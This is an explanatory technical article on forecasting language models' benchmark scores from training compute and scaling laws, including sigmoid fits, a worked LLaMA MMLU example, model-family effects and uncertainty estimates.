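# Forecasting a new model's benchmark scores from compute and observational scaling laws

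## What a benchmark forecast predicts and what it is based on

A benchmark forecast is an estimate of the score a language model will get on a standard test, made before anyone has run the test on that model and often before the model exists. Developers want these estimates because large training runs are expensive and they would like to know in advance how well the model will perform. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that governments and economists want them too, since decisions on regulation and safety depend on what the next models will be able to do. Forecasters usually work from either the amount of computation that goes into training the model or the scores that it and other models already have on other tests.

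### Scores, compute and loss

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines a benchmark as a curated set of questions and answers that yields an objective measure of performance. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

The model itself is a neural network that its developer trains to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Its size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training takes, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied the estimate that nearly everyone still uses. Running one token through the network costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs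 about twice that again. The total is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens needs

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training compute comes to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this figure for Meta's Llama-2 7B.

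Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative logarithm; the loss is the average of these. A model that typically gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a loss of about 2.3. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute when the developer divides that compute well between model size and data:

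$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, wherever on the scale one starts. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, this is a straight line, and a straight line is easy to extend.

Later work changed the formula. The version now in widest use, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, has separate terms for parameters and data and adds a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of training removes:

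$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which popularised this form, reports more than 400 training runs and concludes that every doubling of model size should go with a doubling of the training text. Its test case, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute because it was trained on four times as much text. Compute alone therefore does not determine the loss. Many developers now deliberately train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that this practice, called overtraining, makes raw compute figures hard to compare between models.

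Loss is the most predictable quantity in this field, but even loss forecasts become less accurate as they extrapolate further. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which the Chinchilla formula was fitted to low-compute runs and then applied to runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The errors grew as the compute gap widened.

A base model has only been pretrained. Post-training is the later tuning that turns it into a usable product, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Dozens of post-trained models can be made from one base model, and their scores can differ considerably even though their pretraining compute is the same. The size of the differences depends on the test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language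 Model Capabilities*, found that base models score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them on hard competition mathematics and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same recipe, such as Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. More compute reliably means more capability within a family, but models from different families can differ greatly in capability at the same compute because their data and methods differ. Fitting a separate curve to each family would account for these differences, but it can't be done with any confidence because, as Ruan and colleagues note, a family usually has only three to five members.

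### From loss to accuracy

Test scores are less predictable than loss, partly because they have upper and lower limits. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) add in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in the benchmark can keep it from reaching 100%. A model that knows nothing still gets 25% on four-option questions by guessing. Between these limits, the score may rise gradually or suddenly. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) plotted the scores of eight models of increasing size from the GPT-3 project against their loss. Scores on most kinds of task improved steadily, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters did not improve at all at first, and then improved very fast. It would have been almost impossible to predict from the flat part alone when the improvement would begin.

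Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues traced step by step. The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, rises smoothly with compute. But the test compares the correct answer only with the few wrong answers on offer, and marks the question right if the correct answer is the most probable of them. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, as the scaling law predicted, but raises that of the most tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%, it gets the question wrong despite giving the correct answer a higher probability than before.

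On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the first quantity had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Only 40% of questions had a correlation that high after they restricted the probabilities to the listed options, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations again. Averaging over a whole benchmark reduces the noise in these single-question results, so a total score is easier to forecast than an individual answer, but predicting it from first principles also requires knowing how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with compute.

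Two 2025 papers disagree about whether benchmark scores improve predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy scales predictably with training compute and that a simple law describes the relationship directly.

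This disagreement is partly about what counts as predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho asked whether accuracy follows a straight line once the loss has been suitably transformed, and they counted sudden jumps as failures even though an S-shaped curve can describe a jump after the fact. But the results themselves also differ. They compared two studies that used the same training text and the same test, CommonsenseQA, and found a clean trend in one and a rise and fall in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. It seems safest for a forecaster to check whether accuracy is predictable for each benchmark and test set-up.

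### Four questions that sound alike

The question "What will a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score on this benchmark?" has at least three good answers, and people who ask it often mean a different question.

A developer may want to forecast the scores of one planned model. The developer knows the model's data and training recipe, and can train small versions first and extrapolate from their results. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses this approach. People outside the company usually cannot do this.

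An outsider who knows only a new model's training compute can estimate the average score of models trained with that much compute. Plotted against compute, these averages form a curve through the middle of the individual scores. Many models will score well above or below the curve, even if it estimates the average correctly.

Someone setting a budget may care more about the best score attainable at that compute with good post-training. Zhang and colleagues estimate this as a capability boundary, the score that only 2% of post-trained models at a given pretraining compute exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they estimate the boundary at 83% on IFEval and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. A model that scores below the boundary is not evidence against the estimate, because nearly all models should.

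The fourth question is what the best score in the world will be at a given date, with no amount of compute specified. The answer depends on how fast developers increase their spending, how fast their methods improve, and how much additional compute raises scores. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates to predict that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, or 54% with only a simple set-up around the model. The research group Epoch AI tracks a similar quantity on its general capability scale. The world's best score on that scale has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

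Mixing these up leads people to misjudge forecasts. The best model of the year is expected to beat a curve of average scores, so that result doesn't show the curve was wrong. A forecast by date can fail because companies bought fewer chips than usual, even if the relation between compute and scores still holds.

### Scoring a forecast

For example, a forecaster might fit a curve to the benchmark scores of models released up to the end of 2024 and use it to predict the scores of three models from 2025.

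| Model | Forecast score | Actual score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 41% | +1 |
| B | 55% | 50% | −5 |
| C | 62% | 69% | +7 |

The residual is the actual score minus the forecast, so model C scored above the curve and model B scored below it. The root mean squared error (RMSE) summarizes the size of the errors in one number. It is the square root of the average squared residual. Here the squared residuals are 1, 25 and 49, which average 25, so the RMSE is 5 percentage points, usually written in papers as 0.05. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the RMSE is higher than the plain average miss of 4.3 points.

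An RMSE means little without something to compare it with. A forecaster who knew in advance the average of the three actual scores, about 53%, and predicted it for every model would have had an RMSE of nearly 12 points, so the curve did better than that baseline. If the three models had all scored between 50% and 55%, an error of 5 points would have been poor. With their signs kept, the residuals in the table average only +1, so the curve is not consistently too low, and the remaining question is what sets B and C apart.

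None of the three models was used to fit the curve, so this is an out-of-sample test. If the forecaster did the work in 2026, when the 2025 scores were already public, it is also a backtest. Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest on 38 models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted their method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. At each step they rebuilt their measure of general capability using only the models available up to that point, so that information from later models didn't leak into the forecast. Ruan and colleagues divided their models by strength instead. In the standard version, they fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted 30 larger ones. This is a fair test of extending a curve to greater scale but a weaker test of extending it into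 the future, because the small and large models come from overlapping years and share many methods.

If the forecaster had published the exact formula in December 2024, before models A, B and C came out, the forecast would have been preregistered. Preregistration is a stricter test than a backtest, because someone running a backtest already knows roughly how things turned out and can, even in good faith, choose the curve, benchmarks or cut-off that happen to work. Ruan and colleagues preregistered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models collected by 1 September. Four months is a short period, but few other forecasts in this literature have been tested this way.

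### From GPT-3 to capability indices

Finnveden published the first version of his extrapolation in 2020, within months of GPT-3. The eight models had all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which was an inefficient use of compute for most of them. Finnveden therefore fitted scores to loss, then used the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate what it would take to reach a given loss. He drew both straight lines and S-shaped curves, preferred the S-shaped curves as a middle guess, and warned that such projections become much less reliable the further they extend. Follow-up posts, collected under the original title in Finnveden (2023), added results from PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4. Owen (2024) related accuracy directly to compute and, according to Ruan and colleagues, pooled public models from different families. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) report in *Sloth* that Owen's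 best versions used no information about a model's family. They judge that this makes the forecasts less accurate but more general, since the curve then applies to a model from a developer with no track record. Owen also corrected for overtraining by counting, for each model, the least compute that could have reached the same loss, and Pimpale and colleagues adopted this correction.

Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a few capability components, which they extracted from the scores of about 100 public models on ordinary benchmarks and used to predict scores on harder tests. Maia Polo and colleagues then added compute back, with an efficiency term for each model family, which they could estimate from a single tested model. In 2025 Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed every model and benchmark on one scale,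 without using compute or dates. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index value, so for an untested model, the forecaster must first predict the index value from compute or release date.

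## Fitting a curve of accuracy against training compute

The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score from compute is to list existing models with their training compute and scores, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to those points, and read off the score at the new model's compute. The calculation takes a few minutes. Most of the work, and much of the error, comes from choosing which models to include and estimating how much compute was used to train each one.

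### Estimating the compute

If the developer discloses the model's size and the amount of training text, $C = 6ND$ is enough to estimate training compute. LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, has 65.2 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.48 × 10²³ FLOP. $D$ counts the tokens the model processes, so going through the same text twice doubles the compute. Extra rounds of pretraining also count, so Ruan and colleagues added the tokens from both stages for CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code.

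For mixture-of-experts models, $N$ in the formula should be the number of parameters active for each token. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the inactive parameters add no compute. For example, a model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give a figure 15 times too high.

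Even for ordinary models the formula is approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of AI models, estimates the training compute of the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer at 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With that model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, $6ND$ gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which contain many parameters but require almost no arithmetic. In large models these tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters.

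When the developer doesn't disclose size or data, outsiders can work from the hardware instead:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, each capable of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30% utilization, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to calculate operations from the model's size and the amount of training data where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilization.

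The developers of many leading models keep even the hardware details secret. Epoch AI labels a training compute estimate "confident" if it is 90% confident that the estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 31. Estimates based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run, such as the one for GPT-4, usually get the "speculative" label.

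When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, a last resort is to estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits sigmoid curves of score against compute to models with known compute, then finds the compute at which each curve would give the undisclosed model's score. Using that estimate to fit a curve of scores against compute would be circular, because the estimate already assumes the relationship. Epoch AI advises excluding these entries from such analyses, and its database has a field for filtering them out. Pimpale and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2025 forecasts. They used release dates instead of compute because developers no longer published the compute of most frontier models.

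### Turning scores into a straight line

Accuracy can't follow a straight line for long because it can't exceed 100%. Forecasters usually transform the scores so that a straight line becomes plausible, fit the line, and then reverse the transformation.

First, the forecaster removes the part of the score that guessing would give. If $A$ is accuracy and $\gamma$ is the guessing rate, or floor, the rescaled score is

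$$p = \frac{A-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Rescaled accuracy is 0 for a model that only guesses and 1 for a perfect one. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual convention of setting the floor at 25% for four-option questions and at zero for open-answer questions.

Next comes the logit, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. It runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and equals zero when $p$ is one half. The two steps collapse into one expression, and the forecaster fits a straight line to it by ordinary regression:

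$$\ln\frac{A-\gamma}{1-A} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} C$$

The slope $\beta$ is the number of logits gained for every tenfold increase in compute. The intercept $\alpha$ moves the whole line up or down. Solving for $A$ turns the line back into an S-shaped curve:

$$A = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\log_{10}C)}}$$

This version assumes that a strong enough model could score 100%, and assuming a lower maximum changes the forecast. Some papers use the natural logarithm of compute instead of base 10, which makes the slope of the same curve smaller by a factor of 2.3.

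People usually model the logit as a straight line in the logarithm of compute because this form keeps accuracy within its limits and has fitted many benchmarks reasonably well, though no theory requires it. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to the same logit, which lets the line bend. For one series of models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the resulting curve was similar to an ordinary sigmoid. Two curves can agree closely over the range of the data and still diverge beyond it, so a good fit to existing models is weak evidence about a model with ten times the compute.

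The transformation also causes trouble near the guessing rate. On a four-option test, going from 26% to 27% changes the logit by about 0.71, while going from 60% to 61% changes it by only 0.05. If the fit includes a weak model, luck on a few questions can therefore change the fitted line substantially. A score below 25% has no logit. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, for example, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gets 24.3% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge.

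One solution is to leave these weak models out, though they may be the only evidence about where the curve begins to rise. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* uses only runs that score at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied too much. Another solution is to fit the curve to the accuracies themselves rather than to their logits. Maia Polo and colleagues do this with an error measure that gives large misses less weight than squared error does.

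### A worked example with LLaMA

The four original LLaMA models are old, but they make a convenient example because Meta disclosed their size and training data, and Ruan and colleagues list their MMLU scores alongside those of many other models. The calculation below uses a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%.

| Model | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | MMLU | Rescaled score | Logit | MMLU on the fitted curve |
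|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.40 | 35.7% | 0.143 | −1.79 | 37.9% |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.78 | 47.6% | 0.301 | −0.84 | 43.4% |
| LLaMA 30B | 2.73 | 58.5% | 0.446 | −0.22 | 57.3% |
| LLaMA 65B | 5.48 | 63.9% | 0.519 | 0.08 | 66.1% |

Regression on these four points gives

$$\text{logit}(p) = -0.954 + 1.552\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{23}}\right).$$

The slope is about 1.55 logits per tenfold increase in compute, and the curve reaches its midpoint, an accuracy of 62.5%, at about 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

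Llama-3-70B was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 63 times 10²³. The base-10 logarithm of 63 is 1.799, so the line gives a logit of −0.954 + 1.552 × 1.799 = 1.84. That corresponds to a rescaled score of 0.863 and an accuracy of 25% + 75% × 0.863, or 89.7%. The table shows this forecast and three others from the same curve.

| Model | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Forecast | Actual | Residual (points) |
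|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.84 | 44.1% | 43.8% | −0.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 | 71.3% | 69.8% | −1.5 |
| Falcon-180B | 37.8 | 86.3% | 69.6% | −16.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.0 | 89.7% | 79.2% | −10.5 |

The curve predicts accuracy very well for Llama 2, Meta's next generation, and badly for the two largest models. Llama-2-7B isn't much of a test of extrapolation, since its training compute is within the range of the original four models. Llama-2-70B used only 1.5 times as much compute as the top of that range, while Llama-3-70B used 11.5 times as much.

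Distance can't be the whole explanation, however. Falcon-180B is closer to the fitted range than Llama-3-70B, yet its prediction was further off. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* extrapolated by up to 6.7 times in compute, almost as far as Falcon-180B is from LLaMA 65B, with an average error below 3 points. But it did so within a controlled series of training runs, while Falcon-180B comes from a different developer than LLaMA 65B, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and was trained on different data.

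The curve's errors look different when measured in compute. The curve predicts that a model needs about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach Llama-3-70B's actual score, but Meta used 3.7 times as much. Falcon-180B was trained with 5.2 times the compute that the curve predicts for its score.

The original four points showed some sign of this error. The two middle models score above the fitted curve and the two outer ones below it, which suggests that the real relationship bends more than the sigmoid does. A line through the two largest models has a slope of 0.97 and gives 81.3% for Llama-3-70B, only 2 points too high. But a forecaster who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to prefer that line to the one through all four, so this result doesn't justify always using the two largest models.

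The fitting method matters less here. Fitting the sigmoid directly to the accuracies lowers the slope to about 1.42 and the forecast for Llama-3-70B to 88%.

### How much an error in compute matters

Doubling the compute adds 0.301 to its logarithm, which adds 0.47 to the logit with the LLaMA slope. This changes the forecast most around the midpoint of the curve, where it rises nearly 9 points, from 58.1% to 66.9%. The curve is flatter higher up, so the effect is smaller there. The forecast for Llama-3-70B is 89.7%, and correcting it would give 84.8% if the compute estimate were too high by a factor of two, or 93.2% if it were too low by the same factor.

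Epoch AI's confidence labels cover much larger errors. Take a model with a forecast of 62.5% on the LLaMA curve:

| Possible error in compute | Range of forecasts |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 54–71% |
| Factor of 3 ("confident") | 49–76% |
| Factor of 10 ("likely") | 38–87% |
| Factor of 31 ("speculative") | 32–93% |

If the compute estimate is speculative, the curve is therefore almost no help in predicting the score of a model in the middle of the curve's range. A benchmark with a gentler slope would have a narrower range of predicted scores, but compute would also be a weaker predictor of the score.

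If the formula overstated every model's compute by 30%, the fitted intercept would shift to compensate and the forecasts would stay the same. Errors that differ from model to model can change a forecast, whether they affect the model being forecast or the models on the list. Random errors in the listed models' compute spread the points out sideways, which tends to make the fitted slope too shallow. The curve then underestimates the gain from a large increase in compute, the opposite of the error in the LLaMA example.

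### Why each model family has its own line

Ruan and colleagues give the line a separate slope and intercept for every combination of model family and benchmark. The intercept reflects how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret it as efficiency and expect it to absorb whatever the forecaster can't observe, such as data quality. The slope reflects how quickly the family improves with more compute.

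Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family differs from LLaMA in both slope and level. Seven of its models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, give a slope on MMLU of 1.02, well below LLaMA's 1.55. But at 10²³ FLOP, Qwen1.5's curve is at 58%, compared with 46% for LLaMA. If both trends continued, LLaMA would overtake Qwen1.5 at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither family has a model trained with that much compute, and the crossing is probably a result of extending two uncertain slopes too far.

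A single line fitted to all 11 models has a slope of 1.09. Every LLaMA model scores below this line and every Qwen1.5 model scores above it. The RMSE on these same models is 5.2 points, compared with 1.9 points when each family has its own line. Some of that improvement is automatic, because two lines have more parameters than one, but the consistent signs of the residuals show a real difference between the families that the single line doesn't capture.

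The differences get larger when more model families are included. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and scores 30.9% on MMLU, not far above guessing. Qwen1.5-14B used slightly less compute and scores 69.4%. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that base models with more compute often score lower than ones with less. When Pimpale and colleagues backtested compute, adjusted for overtraining, as a predictor, they got an RMSE of 0.102, or about 10 points.

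Pooling can also bias the slope. Newer families tend to have both more compute and better training methods. If one line is fitted through old small models and new large ones, its slope includes the gains from better training, so it is too steep for a developer who plans to scale up a fixed recipe. If the small models are newer than the large ones, the slope is too shallow. Adding more models would reduce random error in the slope but not remove this bias.

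A single compute figure also doesn't show how the developer divided the compute between model size and data. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore use the numbers of parameters and training tokens as separate inputs, so each can have its own effect on the score.

Fitting a separate line to each family requires at least two models from that family, and preferably many more. A common compromise is to estimate one slope from many families and give each family its own intercept, which requires only one tested model per family. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, found support for this kind of borrowing when they fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 existing models. Families scaled differently, but they were often similar enough to predict a model's behaviour using scaling-law parameters from other families and a single model of the same architecture.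 However, the study mainly predicted loss, not accuracy.

Giving each family its own intercept but a shared slope improves the prediction for Llama-3-70B. Fitted this way, LLaMA and Qwen1.5 give a slope of 1.10 logits per tenfold increase in compute. Llama-3-8B scores 66.5% on MMLU with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and extrapolating from there gives 83.4% for the 70-billion-parameter model, about 4 points too high instead of 10. The error is still large for Falcon-180B. Extrapolating from Falcon-40B with the same slope gives 80.2%, nearly 11 points above the actual score. Falcon gained only 0.57 logits per tenfold increase in compute between those two models, and changing the intercept can't correct for that difference in slope.

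Knowing a model's family doesn't always improve the forecast. Maia Polo and colleagues report that for some benchmarks, a version of their method with one intercept for all families had errors similar to those of more complete versions. A forecaster can check whether family information helps by leaving out one family at a time and comparing how well each version predicts that family's scores.

### Why averages are easier to forecast than single tasks

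A forecast of the average score over many tasks is usually more accurate than a forecast for any one of them. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) tested this on a model with 6.9 billion parameters and found that the average error rate was predictable, while results on individual tasks were much noisier. This held for models trained on three collections of text. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen similarly found that compute predicted the aggregate score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks.

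Part of the reason is ordinary averaging. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 6 points on each of 20 tasks. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel and the typical error of the average is only 1.3 points. Usually they are not independent, since a model with unusually good training data will score above its forecast on many tasks at once, and averaging doesn't remove that shared error. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the typical error of the average is 3.5 points, and adding more tasks would not bring it below 3.3.

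A forecast for a small test can also miss by several points even if the curve is perfect, because the score depends partly on which questions the test includes. A score of 50% on a 200-question test has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. On a test with 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, the error is 0.4 points.

Averaging also makes the curve rise gradually if the tasks on a benchmark improve suddenly at different amounts of compute, such as one at 10²² FLOP and another at 10²³. A forecaster can then see the trend long before every task has started to improve. Averaging can also hide tasks whose scores fall with scale, which a rising sigmoid can't describe.

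Forecasts for single tasks are sometimes fairly accurate. On 66 tasks, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56% for logistic curves, which are sigmoids of the kind described here. A neural network that also used the model's earlier scores during training reduced the error to 1.99%. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* reports errors below 2 points on four tasks, including MMLU, but an average of 4 points over all its tasks. These methods use information about the training run that an outsider with only a compute estimate lacks.

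Average accuracy is also of little use for many purposes. A company that wants a model for programming gains little from an accurate forecast of its average score across programming, history and common sense. A forecast average of 60% would be correct for a model that scores 60% on every task and for one that scores 90% on half the tasks and 30% on the rest.

### How uncertain the forecast is

Forecasters often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw models at random from the original list, allowing repeats, then fit the curve to this new sample and record the forecast. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the forecasts shows how much the result depends on which models happened to be on the list. Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap samples for their forecasts of AI agents.

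Resampling does not work well with four models. There are 256 equally likely ways to draw four models with replacement from the LLaMA list. In 84 of them, only two different models appear, so the fitted line goes through those two points. The forecast for Llama-3-70B then ranges from 81.3% to 99.7%, depending on the pair. In four other draws, the same model appears every time, so the slope cannot be estimated.

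*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which deals with forecasts of loss, explains that the bootstrap measures the uncertainty of the fitted curve, not how far a new model is likely to be from it. Adding models to the fit makes the curve more certain, but individual models remain just as scattered around it. A forecaster who reports only the bootstrap range will therefore be too confident about the next model.

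The standard formula for a prediction interval in linear regression includes both kinds of uncertainty. For the LLaMA fit, it gives a 95% range for Llama-3-70B of about 50% to 99%. The slope could be anywhere between 0.2 and 2.9. The actual score of 79.2% is well inside the range, so the uncertainty is large enough to account for the 10-point miss, but the range is too wide to be of much practical use. It also assumes that the new model belongs to the same family and that the straight line continues, and four points cannot establish either assumption.

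*Practical Scaling Laws* instead uses conformal prediction, which bases the range on the method's errors on models left out of the fit. If the forecast is for a larger model, the left-out models must also be larger than the ones used for fitting. Someone with 30 models could fit the curve to the smallest 15, record how far off it is on the next 10, and use those errors to set the width of the range. Four models are too few to split this way.

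A longer list can be less informative than it seems if many of its models are related. The seven Qwen1.5 models have the same developer and similar data, so if one of them is unusually good for its compute, the others probably are too. A bootstrap that draws individual models counts them as seven separate pieces of evidence and makes the range too narrow. Drawing whole families avoids this but requires a reasonable number of them. Models within a family still vary randomly. Choshen and colleagues found that models can differ noticeably when only the random starting point of training changes, so they sometimes recommend training several small models instead of one larger one.

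Cai and colleagues use a statistical model in which all members of a model family share a hidden set of abilities. They used 285 models from 170 families, counting a base model and its post-trained version as separate families. To forecast an untested model's score, their method repeatedly draws plausible values for the general scaling parameters and the family's abilities, then draws a score from the resulting distribution. The middle 95% of those scores can serve as a prediction interval. Results from smaller members of the family narrow the interval because they show how efficient the family is. If no model in the family has been tested, the forecaster has to allow for the full variation between developers.

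## Setting the floor and ceiling of the curve

The LLaMA curve in the previous section ran from 25% to 100%. The 25% floor is easy to defend because it is the score expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. The 100% ceiling is an assumption. Choosing a different ceiling hardly changes forecasts for weak models, but it can change the forecast for a strong one by several points.

If $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, $\gamma$ is the floor and $c$ is the ceiling, the sigmoid becomes

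$$A = \gamma + \frac{c-\gamma}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\log_{10}C)}}.$$

### Why weak models barely constrain the ceiling

Low on the curve, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is close to

$$A \approx \gamma + (c-\gamma)\,e^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta\log_{10}C}.$$

The ceiling and the intercept $\alpha$ now appear only in the product $(c-\gamma)e^{\alpha}$, so a forecaster can lower the ceiling, raise the intercept to compensate, and get nearly the same curve. Statisticians call such parameters poorly identified because the data determine the product but not its two factors.

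For example, take two curves with the same slope and a floor of 25%, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 90%. Raising the second curve's intercept by 0.143 makes the curves nearly match close to the floor. The second curve is only 0.03 points lower when the first is at 28.8%, and less than half a point lower when the first is at 40%. The gap grows to 2.7 points at the first curve's midpoint of 62.5% and approaches 10 points as the curves near their ceilings. A 200-question test has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, so it couldn't distinguish these curves until well past the midpoint.

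The ceiling shows up in the data only when scores begin to level off. A sigmoid is steepest halfway between its floor and its ceiling, so a forecaster who can locate the steepest point can work out the ceiling. But this requires many models near that point, and it assumes the real relationship is as symmetric as the formula.

### The LLaMA forecast under different ceilings

Repeating the LLaMA regression with a 90% ceiling gives a slope of 1.68 instead of 1.55. The predicted logit for Llama-3-70B is then 2.30, which is 91% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, or an accuracy of 84.1%. The table compares this with other ceilings.

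| Assumed ceiling | RMSE on the four LLaMA models (points) | Forecast for Llama-2-70B | Forecast for Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | 71.3% | 89.7% |
| 95% | 2.6 | 70.8% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| 80% | 2.2 | 68.6% | 77.5% |
| Actual score | | 69.8% | 79.2% |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 90% changes the fit to the original models by 0.2 points and the forecast for Llama-3-70B by almost 6 points. The forecast for Llama-2-70B, which is far closer to the fitted range, changes much less.

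Estimating the ceiling by regression from only four models gives a poor forecast, even though the lower ceilings fit slightly better. The best-fitting ceiling is about 65%, just above LLaMA 65B's score of 63.9%, because gains are smaller between the larger models and the fitted curve levels off to match. The forecast for Llama-3-70B is then also about 65%, which is 14 points too low. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the forecast was 10 points too high.

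The 80% ceiling gives the most accurate forecast in the table, but it is not the true limit. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) cites MMLU scores above 90% as a reason for building a harder test, and those scores rule out both 80% and 90% as ceilings. The lower ceilings help here because they make the curve bend sooner, which fits the LLaMA data better for some other reason. The forecast for Falcon-180B is still 12 points too high with a 90% ceiling and nearly 7 points too high with an 80% one.

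### Ceilings used in published forecasts

Ruan and colleagues multiply their sigmoid by a scale parameter, which they fit within the range 0.8 to 1.0. They write the formula for the error rate, where this parameter would cap the error, but they say they fitted accuracy, where it caps the score. The fitted value was 1 in most of their experiments. This is weak evidence that the true ceiling was 100%, because 1 was the highest value they allowed and they fitted the curves to the weaker models. The lower limit of 0.8 is still useful because it prevents failures like a LLaMA curve that flattens at 65%.

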